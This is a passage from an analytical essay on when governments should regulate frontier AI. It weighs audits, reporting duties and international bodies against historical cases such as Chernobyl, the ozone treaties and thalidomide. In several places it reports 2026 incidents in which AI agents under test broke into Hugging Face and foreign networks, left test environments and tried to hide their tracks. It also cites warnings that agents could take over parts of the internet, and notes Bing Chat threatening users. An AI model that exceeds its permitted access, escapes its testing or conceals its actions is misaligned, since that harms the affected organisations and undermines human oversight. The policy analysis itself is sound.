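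Kapoor and Narayanan most sharply criticise policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on open weights. Malicious actors can ignore a licence requirement, and the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions could gain only that much time. To gain more, governments would have to keep extending their control over what people may publish and research. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider it illegitimate for a state to restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

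They would rather put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could pay security experts to find flaws in hospital software, or improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that institutions should prepare to react to surprises instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

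Calling their position "waiting" is therefore slightly unfair, since they want governments to do a good deal before any disaster. They also list transparency and auditing among the measures that both camps support. Their argument is a strong objection to a licensing scheme that could stop training runs, but it hardly applies to the audits in Illinois.

The argument is weakest where it infers from slow adoption that danger will also develop slowly. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new tool, but a criminal can use it without waiting for institutional approval. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and base their argument about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders instead. That balance could change much faster than working habits do.

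### The case against waiting for proof

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He has since signed laws on auditors. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to arguments like the one he gave for the veto. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but think that demanding too much before passing any rule makes evidence harder to obtain.

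One reason to act before harm is visible is that companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions behind it, so other developers could learn little from the failure. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid creating evidence of problems. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help the other side in court.

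Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can quickly count how often a model insults a particular group, but measuring how millions of conversations affect people's opinions is far harder. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that are hard to study, however serious they are.

A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for test runs. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that one is unlikely, particularly since the models keep changing.

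Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation have an interest in calling for more research. They point to the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In AI, they criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, because five of the authors, including a vice-president at Meta, did not disclose ties to for-profit companies.

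Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies fought regulation for decades, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit law. And if missing evidence never counted against a rule, a government could justify almost any restriction by pointing to a danger that nobody had yet studied.

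### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues avoid that conclusion by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label gives people information they don't have.

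This brings them closer to Bommasani's group than the dispute suggests. The group asked for strong evidence before "highly committal policy", which does not rule out lighter rules in the meantime. It also called for registering models, reporting incidents and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain mainly that the group's article gave regulators no particular role in this and set milestones too vague to tell when researchers had met them.

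Their list has fifteen goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and Britain only one, an AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since introduced several of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks governments to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

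The break-even model shows why people who disagree about so much can agree on this. Suppose that a reporting duty costs $0.5 billion and, by making warnings earlier and clearer, raises w from 0.30 to 0.40. It pays for itself if the chance of severe harm is above 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the break-even figure for the $4 billion rules. It also changes the case for those rules. With w at 0.40 they would add only $100 billion of protection, so their break-even chance would double to 4 per cent. A good reporting system therefore weakens the argument for heavy early rules, unless the reports show that the danger is greater than people thought. (These figures are invented too.)

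Some developers may worry that reporting will gradually lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to pass them, and that a democracy should not need protection from such information. This argument is convincing up to a point, but officials can misread reports.

Reports are also of little use to a government without staff who can understand them. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that building the capacity to govern very powerful AI will take years, so governments need to start before such systems exist. Hiring and training experts is fairly easy to reverse, and the experts would be useful under almost any later policy.

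But evidence alone doesn't prevent harm. If the first clear sign of a danger could itself be a catastrophe, as with an engineered pandemic, better reporting may raise w very little. Some limit on what developers may release would then have to come before the evidence is complete.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 were the warning

Whether the 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts as a warning depends on what evidence people require before acting. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing "mass casualties". By that standard the attack was not a warning, because the disclosed damage was limited, as Scientific American noted. But a government that waits for mass casualties would act only after the harm had occurred.

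Several leaders of AI companies treat the incidents as a warning, including the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, who called them early warning shots. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei did not say how likely this was.

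Many cybersecurity specialists instead blame ordinary carelessness. In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered the systems of several Indian organisations by using exposed passwords and misconfigured cloud services. Sandeep Shukla, who directs a technology institute in Hyderabad, said the lesson was "about our organisations failing to do their job" rather than about AI tools leaving their test environments (The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*).

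Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between the two in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay written after the summer's attacks. They agree with the security specialists that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents without substantial investment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and think urgent action on AI-driven cyberattacks is justified.

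They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. All three mistakes made w look higher than it was, which weakens the original case for waiting.

They also feel vindicated in having expected bad behaviour to become visible gradually. They argue that the agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, the world will usually get a warning before a disaster.

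The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it includes only known incidents and would miss an agent that hid its tracks well. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but none of the Indian organisations noticed theirs. CERT-In learned of those cases because AI companies chose to report them. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, therefore calls for detection that doesn't depend on the developers' good faith.

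How far the incidents should raise anyone's estimate of p also depends on which of the two main readings is right. Someone who began at 2 per cent would reach 8 per cent, the higher break-even figure, only if such incidents were a little over four times as likely in a world heading for severe harm as in one that is not. If carelessness explains the incidents, that ratio is close to one, because careless companies would have had break-ins in either world. If the incidents show that agents are becoming harder to control as they improve, the ratio could be much higher. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models in the attack were running with reduced safeguards, so the attack is good evidence of what can go wrong inside a laboratory but not of how products on sale would behave.

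By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, the warning for cyberattacks has therefore arrived. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because hackers and agents make many small intrusions that people can learn from, whereas the first successful attack with an engineered virus might be the largest. A government could reasonably set w high for one risk and low for the other, and choose its early rules accordingly.

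Even a clear warning helps only if people act on it quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988. It calls such accidents inevitable, and even welcome when they do little damage, because institutions learn from them what to fix. The United States announced a national response team five weeks after the worm, but the team had four part-time staff, and the wider network of such teams was not complete until 2005. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is roughly right, a response that slow would prevent almost none of the harm.

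## What earlier technologies show about acting early

Whether governments can safely wait depends partly on how fast they act once a warning comes. In the break-even model, a fast and effective response means a high w. Responses to earlier dangers give some idea of how fast governments can act and what slows them down.

| Response | What people knew | What governments did | How long it took | What a shock changed |
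|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Nuclear weapons could destroy cities | Founded a new agency | Almost 12 years from Hiroshima | Plans for international control got a hearing but failed at first |
| Accident conventions, 1986 | Reactors could fail badly | Agreed to report accidents and help each other | 5 months from Chernobyl | Voluntary guidelines became binding duties |
| Stronger nuclear inspections, 1997 | Inspectors saw little beyond declared sites | Agreed on wider access | 6 years from the discovery of Iraq's programme | States accepted more intrusion |
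| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | A theory, without proof of global damage | Agreed on research, then on limits | 13 years from the theory | Later proof led to tighter limits |
| US drug law, 1962 | Drug rules were weak | Required proof that drugs work | 3 years from the first hearings | Thalidomide added safety provisions and votes |
| PCAOB, 2002 | Auditors had conflicts of interest | Created a supervisor | 8 months from Enron's bankruptcy | Self-regulation lost its credibility |
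| International Energy Agency, 1974 | Rich countries depended on imported oil | Agreed to store and share oil | 13 months from the oil embargo | Importers saw a common interest |

### Twelve years from Hiroshima to the IAEA

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 gave governments an unusually clear warning. The following year the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, which would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) describes the first efforts at control, from 1946 to 1948, as a failure.

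President Dwight Eisenhower tried again with a speech in December 1953. In October 1956, 81 nations approved the IAEA's statute, which took effect the following July (IAEA Bulletin, *Milestones in the History of the IAEA*, 2016). While governments negotiated the statute, three countries had nuclear weapons, up from one in 1945, according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*.

Hiroshima made governments consider bolder ideas. Another work in Hatz's review found that between 1944 and 1951 they seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. But they could not agree on them. One lesson researchers draw for AI is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That is a problem for OpenAI's idea of a US-led body.

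### Five months after Chernobyl

Governments moved much faster after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks that summer. One obliges states to give early notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can help each other. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, and the notification convention took effect a month later.

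The drafters had earlier work to build on. In the 1960s the IAEA had worked on a treaty on emergency assistance, but its board came to judge it unattainable. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, governments again saw the benefits of a binding treaty but expected it to take too long. They settled for voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

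Governments also used to consider reactor safety a national matter, because a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country. They gave up that view when Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. The same view would be hard to defend for AI even now, since agents under test have already entered foreign computer systems.

This history suggests that some responses are fast because they go through an existing institution, which has members, staff and a place to meet, and may have a draft ready. The founders of a new institution have to negotiate all of that first.

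After Chernobyl, governments quickly accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents, which was the easier part of the problem. But they took until 1994, eight years after the disaster, to adopt a convention with international safety benchmarks for preventing accidents.

It is also unclear whether the notification convention would have helped at Chernobyl. Soviet officials had helped draft the earlier guidelines and still delayed disclosing the accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation at the IAEA, said they had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would spread abroad. AI companies may also struggle to judge the scale of an incident early, since people at first greatly underestimated the attack on Hugging Face.

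### Six years after Iraq

Having an institution in place did not make the next reform quick. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA had missed it, although some of the work was done in buildings next to ones its inspectors visited. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes this mainly to the inspection rules, which essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities.

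The IAEA soon made the changes that its existing powers allowed. In 1992, for example, it changed what states had to tell it about the design of their nuclear facilities, and when. Broader access required a new legal agreement, and the IAEA's board did not approve a model text until May 1997. Each state then had to accept the new agreement separately. By the end of 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force, while 47 had only the old one, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

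Even this took favourable conditions. Rosenthal and colleagues consider American leadership essential, and note that Iraq, having lost the war, could not influence the talks. The nuclear powers also had to accept some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, but China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. The final text requires reports only on exports, with no systematic verification.

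An AI body seeking similar powers would be in a weaker position, because the US government opposes global regulation of AI and the countries with the most to hide would be the most powerful ones in the negotiations. A more realistic lesson from Iraq is that an institution should be able to make some improvements to its methods without a new treaty, as the IAEA did in 1992.

### New bodies that opened quickly

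Some new bodies have taken months rather than years to create. The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after an accounting scandal. Congress passed the law that created the PCAOB the following July, a month after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed an even larger accounting fraud. The Senate vote was 99 to 0. Until then, American accountants had largely supervised themselves. Two years earlier, the industry had blocked some of the limits the financial markets regulator wanted to place on auditors' consulting work.

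The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was a new body, but Congress could create it without asking any other country. A legislature that wanted a national AI audit supervisor could set one up just as quickly, but an international inspectorate would take longer because it would need each government's consent.

The International Energy Agency is a better test because it was both new and international. Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States and some of its allies in October 1973. By November 1974, sixteen oil-importing countries had signed an agreement to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a severe shortage. In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cites this agency and FATF as evidence that governments can build institutions quickly. The author recommends deciding what an AI body has to do, then giving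 it the experts and budget to do it.

That is sensible advice, but the founders of the International Energy Agency had two advantages. They set it up within the OECD, so they did not have to build an organisation from scratch. They also wanted much the same thing, and did not need the oil producers' permission to build up their own stocks. France chose to stay out until 1992. A group of countries worried about AI could similarly share warnings and strengthen its own computer defences within a year or so, but it could not inspect American or Chinese developers unless their governments agreed.

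How many governments must agree and how far their interests differ therefore matter at least as much as whether an institution already exists. Quick agreements also do not always last. The same article praises the OECD's 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax, but says the effort unravelled when Donald Trump withdrew the United States.

### The drug law that began with prices

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drugs in 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements misled them, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The hearings began three years before the US drug law of 1962, though that law is often described as a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it.

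When thalidomide became a scandal in the United States in 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver reintroduced his drug legislation with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President John F. Kennedy signed it eight days later. Manufacturers had previously been able to start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law required them to prove that a drug worked before selling it, and to report serious side effects afterwards.

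As after Chernobyl, earlier preparation made a quick response possible. It also influenced what the law contained. The law required proof that drugs work, but that requirement would not by itself have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. In the rush after a disaster, legislators may pass whatever text is ready, so those who want a good AI law have a reason to draft one beforehand.

The United States also avoided the worst of the thalidomide disaster under the old law, because one official had the power to ask for evidence and insisted on it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer had not supplied enough evidence that it was safe. The FDA links thalidomide to 17 babies born with deformities in the United States, compared with thousands in other countries.

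Her refusal did not cover testing, however, and the manufacturer had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients took it. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls this an unregulated clinical trial. The AI break-ins of 2026 exposed the same gap in the oversight of testing.

### Limiting CFCs before the proof

The ozone treaties are the best-known example of governments acting before they had proof of harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. That layer, high in the atmosphere, protects people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Over the next few years, estimates of the damage fluctuated widely, and some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on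 the whole theory, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*.

Twenty nations signed the Vienna Convention in 1985. It provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. Governments agreed on limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, stresses how little negotiators knew when they agreed to the protocol. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. In 1985, British scientists had reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. A scientific panel did not confirm the link to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing.

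IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives the ozone hole a larger role than Benedick does, saying its discovery spurred governments on. Both accounts could be right, since an alarming discovery can move politicians before scientists agree on its cause. Benedick was also the chief American negotiator, so he has some reason to emphasise foresight. If the hole did matter, then with the Montreal Protocol governments acted on a warning before they had proof, which is less impressive than acting without any warning.

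Governments could start with modest limits in the Montreal Protocol because they had designed the treaty to change. Expert panels regularly reviewed the evidence, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. An AI agreement could copy this by starting with a few tests and adding more as researchers learn which ones predict harm.

The economics of the CFC limits would be harder to copy for AI. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980. A refrigerator maker could switch gases and still sell refrigerators. AI developers have no similar substitute that keeps a model's useful abilities and reliably removes the dangerous ones. Even with substitutes in prospect, European producers fought the limits, and they worked so closely with their governments that Benedick's team found an official European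 instruction on a chemical company's letterhead.

The ozone hole also suggests that damage may not appear gradually. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no evident effect on ozone, but above that level the seasonal collapse began. According to Benedick, satellite monitoring gave no warning because the satellites' computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. AI testers could make the same mistake by dismissing a strange result as a fault in the test.

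### Genetically modified crops

Early regulation can also do harm, and many scientists and economists think Europe's rules on genetically modified crops did. The European Community adopted rules on releasing such organisms in 1990, four years before the first genetically modified food, a tomato, went on sale in the United States. From late 1998 to 2004 it approved no new genetically modified crops. A World Trade Organization panel later found that this pause had caused undue delay.

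The feared harm to consumers has not appeared. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Farmers elsewhere have benefited. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, these crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent.

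Defenders of caution have evidence too. The same National Academies committee found little sign that genetic modification had sped up the growth in American crop yields. It also described weeds that had become resistant to a common weedkiller as a major agricultural problem. Regulators who demanded safety tests can argue that the tests partly explain the good record.

The harm from delaying a technology is hard to measure, and golden rice is a disputed example. Scientists modified this rice to provide vitamin A, which many poor children lack. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade because of the delay in introducing it. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover attribute much of the delay to breeding, because the rice did not yet yield as well as local varieties. If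 they are right, lighter regulation would have saved far fewer of those years.

A six-year halt in approvals is a much heavier burden than a safety test before sale. The European case is therefore strong evidence against open-ended pauses, but much weaker evidence against testing or reporting duties. An AI rule that delayed approvals would be easier to defend if it set a deadline for the regulator's decision, as the US drug law did by giving the FDA 180 days.

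### What the comparison cannot show

These cases don't show how often early action works. People remember famous disasters and successful treaties better than dangers that faded or disasters that governments did nothing about. A disaster that never happens leaves especially little evidence. Nobody can observe a world that kept using CFCs, for example. Thalidomide is unusual because other countries sold the drug that Kelsey refused to approve, which gives a rough idea of what she prevented.

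Researchers who study nuclear history have the same problem. According to Hatz, they warn that they cannot directly compare what happened with what might have happened otherwise, that the nuclear age is a single case, and that the surviving records may be biased.

AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that make a slow response more dangerous. The IAEA needed six years to agree on stronger inspections after Iraq. If the computing power used to train frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over the same period. Private ownership can also delay a response, because officials depend on companies for much of what they know. The FDA ran a national campaign to recover thalidomide from doctors, but no agency could recover model weights once they were published.

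Hatz argues that the comparison with nuclear technology still has value despite such differences, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI before anyone copies it. Early research often focused on the 1940s, when scientists were warning about a bomb that did not yet exist, while more recent work often focuses on later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that AI may develop so quickly that the most useful comparison changes before researchers have finished studying it.

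## Objections from cost, competition and concentrated power

Some people who accept that AI could cause severe harm still oppose mandatory audits or an international oversight body. They may expect the rules to protect large companies from smaller rivals, worry that another country will take the lead in AI, or distrust any organisation powerful enough to stop a technology.

### Compliance costs and small companies

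Jeremy Kudon heads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. While Illinois legislators were debating the state's audit law, he called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Startups would have to spend scarce capital on compliance, a cost large companies can absorb far more easily.

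Cost estimates support him on one point, that compliance costs rise much more slowly than the size of the project. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's AI Act, including internal tests, an outside evaluation and paperwork. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the cost was about €820,000, or 1.34 per cent of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computing, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent. The Future Society favoured strict rules and called these costs negligible, but by its own figures compliance costs the smaller project 19 times as much relative to investment.

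The percentages also depend on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society compared a compliance cost of about €1 million for GPT-4 with an investment of €457 million, which included buying the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million, and the same compliance cost is about 2.5 per cent of that. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and up to 17 per cent of development costs. A cost of €400,000 would be 17 per cent of a €2.4 million project, but only 0.02 per cent of a €2 billion one.

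Estimates of staff time are less reliable. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots how long a developer would need to comply with a draft of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. The US government had estimated that an earlier proposal on frontier reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if it covered 15. Industry groups called that far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart put the same proposal to three chatbots, and one's estimate was four times another's, so chatbots are hardly more reliable.

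The usual reply to Kudon is that small companies are exempt. In Illinois, the audit duty applies only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If a company just over both limits paid $1 million for an audit and needed 2,810 hours of legal work at $100 an hour, the total would be about 0.26 per cent of its annual revenue. The same total would be about 26 per cent for a startup with revenue of $5 million, which could be ruinous, but the law does not require that startup to have an audit.

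Kudon expects the audit exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million to weaken, because that is "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. Legislators could address this by raising the limit as the industry grows. Kudon also warns that small companies may meet the definition of a frontier developer by adapting somebody else's large model. They would still need no auditor until their revenue passed the limit.

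The exemption also has a drawback, because revenue is a poor guide to danger. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that may not prioritize selling to outsiders. A company like that could raise billions from investors, train a very large model and never need an audit under the Illinois law. New York's original threshold was $100 million or more spent on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), and would have been more likely to catch such a company. But the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that thresholds of that type could cover harmless systems and miss risky small ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

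Small companies may also come under pressure to get audited even where no law requires it. If hospitals and government departments start to buy only audited models, a startup will need an audit to compete for their business. Brundage and colleagues welcome this pressure because it rewards careful developers. It would also favour companies that can afford audits, unless a public fund covered part of the fee for small companies.

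### Companies that help write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, sees signs of it in international declarations. At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a statement that contained only voluntary commitments. The United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's statement, signed this one. Kak said such wide support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today.

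OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law throughout its passage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Elsewhere in the industry, Kudon's coalition and the trade group TechNet objected to the audits. John Curran, the leader of the state's Senate Republicans, complained instead that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor.

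Legislators then amended the bill to say who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how the auditor would protect company secrets. They added requirements for the safety framework and made large developers pay fees. They also postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue. Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the nonprofit Secure AI had asked for changes, but neither CBS News nor Shaw Local reported who asked for which.

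Neither California's nor New York's final law requires regular audits, as Cooley notes. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the New York draft that Rinehart criticised also included regular audits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and legislative leaders also agreed to lower the penalties and replace the spending threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026). The final version brought some key definitions into line with California's. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

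This history shows that demanding provisions often drop out of a bill, but not who removed them or why. Two leading developers backed the strictest of the three laws, which doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. They may have wanted more safety, a single national standard (the reason OpenAI gave) or a rule that they could meet more easily than their rivals, and we can't tell which from their support alone.

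The law's content is better evidence of whose interests it serves. Illinois lets each developer write the framework that its auditor will apply, which is a large concession to developers, regardless of who asked for it. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the bill a positive step but worried that such modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm".

Companies know things about their models that legislators need to know, so excluding them from the drafting would not solve the problem. A legislature could instead publish every amendment that a company requests. For a body that supervises auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They would also let more than one government appoint and remove board members. These measures make influence easier to see and harder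 to concentrate, though a company can still offer a board member a job later.

### Losing the lead

The US government worries that rules will slow American companies down. It has rejected global governance of AI. In February it also signed a declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Free Malaysia Today reported. If American developers hold back and Chinese ones do not, the world may still get equally dangerous models, and the United States will have lost its lead.

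Nvidia and Meta signed the voluntary White House accord, but Meta did not sign the Paris call. Nvidia sells the chips developers use for training, so it would probably lose sales under any agreement that limited large training runs.

Supporters of an agreement reply that shared rules remove the incentive to race, because nobody falls behind if everyone stops at the same point. A simple game shows when this is true. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The first number in each cell is country A's score and the second is country B's. (All the scores are invented.)

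| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains its developers, A scores 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

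Now suppose the two countries sign an agreement. A country that races while the other complies loses 2 points if inspectors catch it, for instance through trade restrictions. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 1.6 points. Cheating then yields 2.4 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points from keeping the agreement.

| Situation | Expected score for cheating | Is it better to comply, at 3? |
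|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | No |
| Inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations | 2.4 | Yes |
| Inspectors catch 30 per cent | 3.4 | No |
| They catch 80 per cent, but a lead is worth 8 | 6.4 | No |

Even in the second row, each country has to trust the other to comply. If both race, the agreement collapses and neither is penalised, so a country that expects the other to cheat will cheat too. With these scores, A should comply only if it thinks B is more than 62.5 per cent likely to comply. An agreement that starts with small steps and takes effect only once both countries have joined could help build that confidence.

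The reply therefore works best for rules that inspectors can check, such as limits on very large training runs, and works badly for small projects that are easy to hide and for any technology a government expects to give it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that both governments see racing as dangerous. If American officials think the danger is small and the benefits are large, they may score mutual racing at 5 and mutual restraint at 3, and would then have no reason to want an agreement, however good the inspections were.

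The racing argument is much weaker against audits than against a halt. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Illinois legislators that the capabilities of AI models double every four months. At that rate, if a developer stopped all work for a three-week audit, an equally advanced rival would pull about 13 per cent ahead. But auditors can usually work while the company trains its next model, so the rival's lead should be smaller.

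Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand", IPS Journal reported. That is a reason to be careful about detailed limits, and also to test models and share the results so that governments can learn about the technology.

### Delayed benefits

Delay can lead to deaths as well as lost market share. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model would help researchers find a drug that saves 12,000 people a year. If a safety review delays the model and the drug by one month, about 1,000 people will die whom the drug would have saved. The break-even calculation should count these deaths against the review, just as it counts in the review's favor any deaths it prevents from an AI-assisted attack.

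The loss is smaller if something else is delaying the drug. Where companies already have more promising compounds than they can afford to test on patients, finding new ones a month earlier will save few lives. A regulator can also reduce the loss by letting vetted medical researchers use a model while its public release is on hold. This would not help people who might make a discovery by chance, such as a doctor who tries a public model on a puzzling case.

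Audits may even help some of AI's benefits arrive sooner. Brundage and colleagues argue that organisations without their own AI experts would adopt the technology more confidently if they could rely on an independent assessment. Some insurers now refuse to cover harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk, and audit findings could help them do so. Neither effect would make up for a long or open-ended ban.

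### A body that could stop AI development

An official with the power to halt AI projects could misuse that power to punish a company that had criticised a member government, or to delay a favoured company's rival. A group of states could also use the oversight body to keep other states dependent on the group's developers.

Voluntary reviews can also raise this concern. The Trump administration briefed a handful of invited companies on its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, and told them it would not publish the text. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies not at the meeting could not know what the government would expect of them.

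Governments could limit a stronger body in several ways. The table applies four limits to an order withdrawing the model that broke into seven of the fifty practice networks. (The time limits are invented.)

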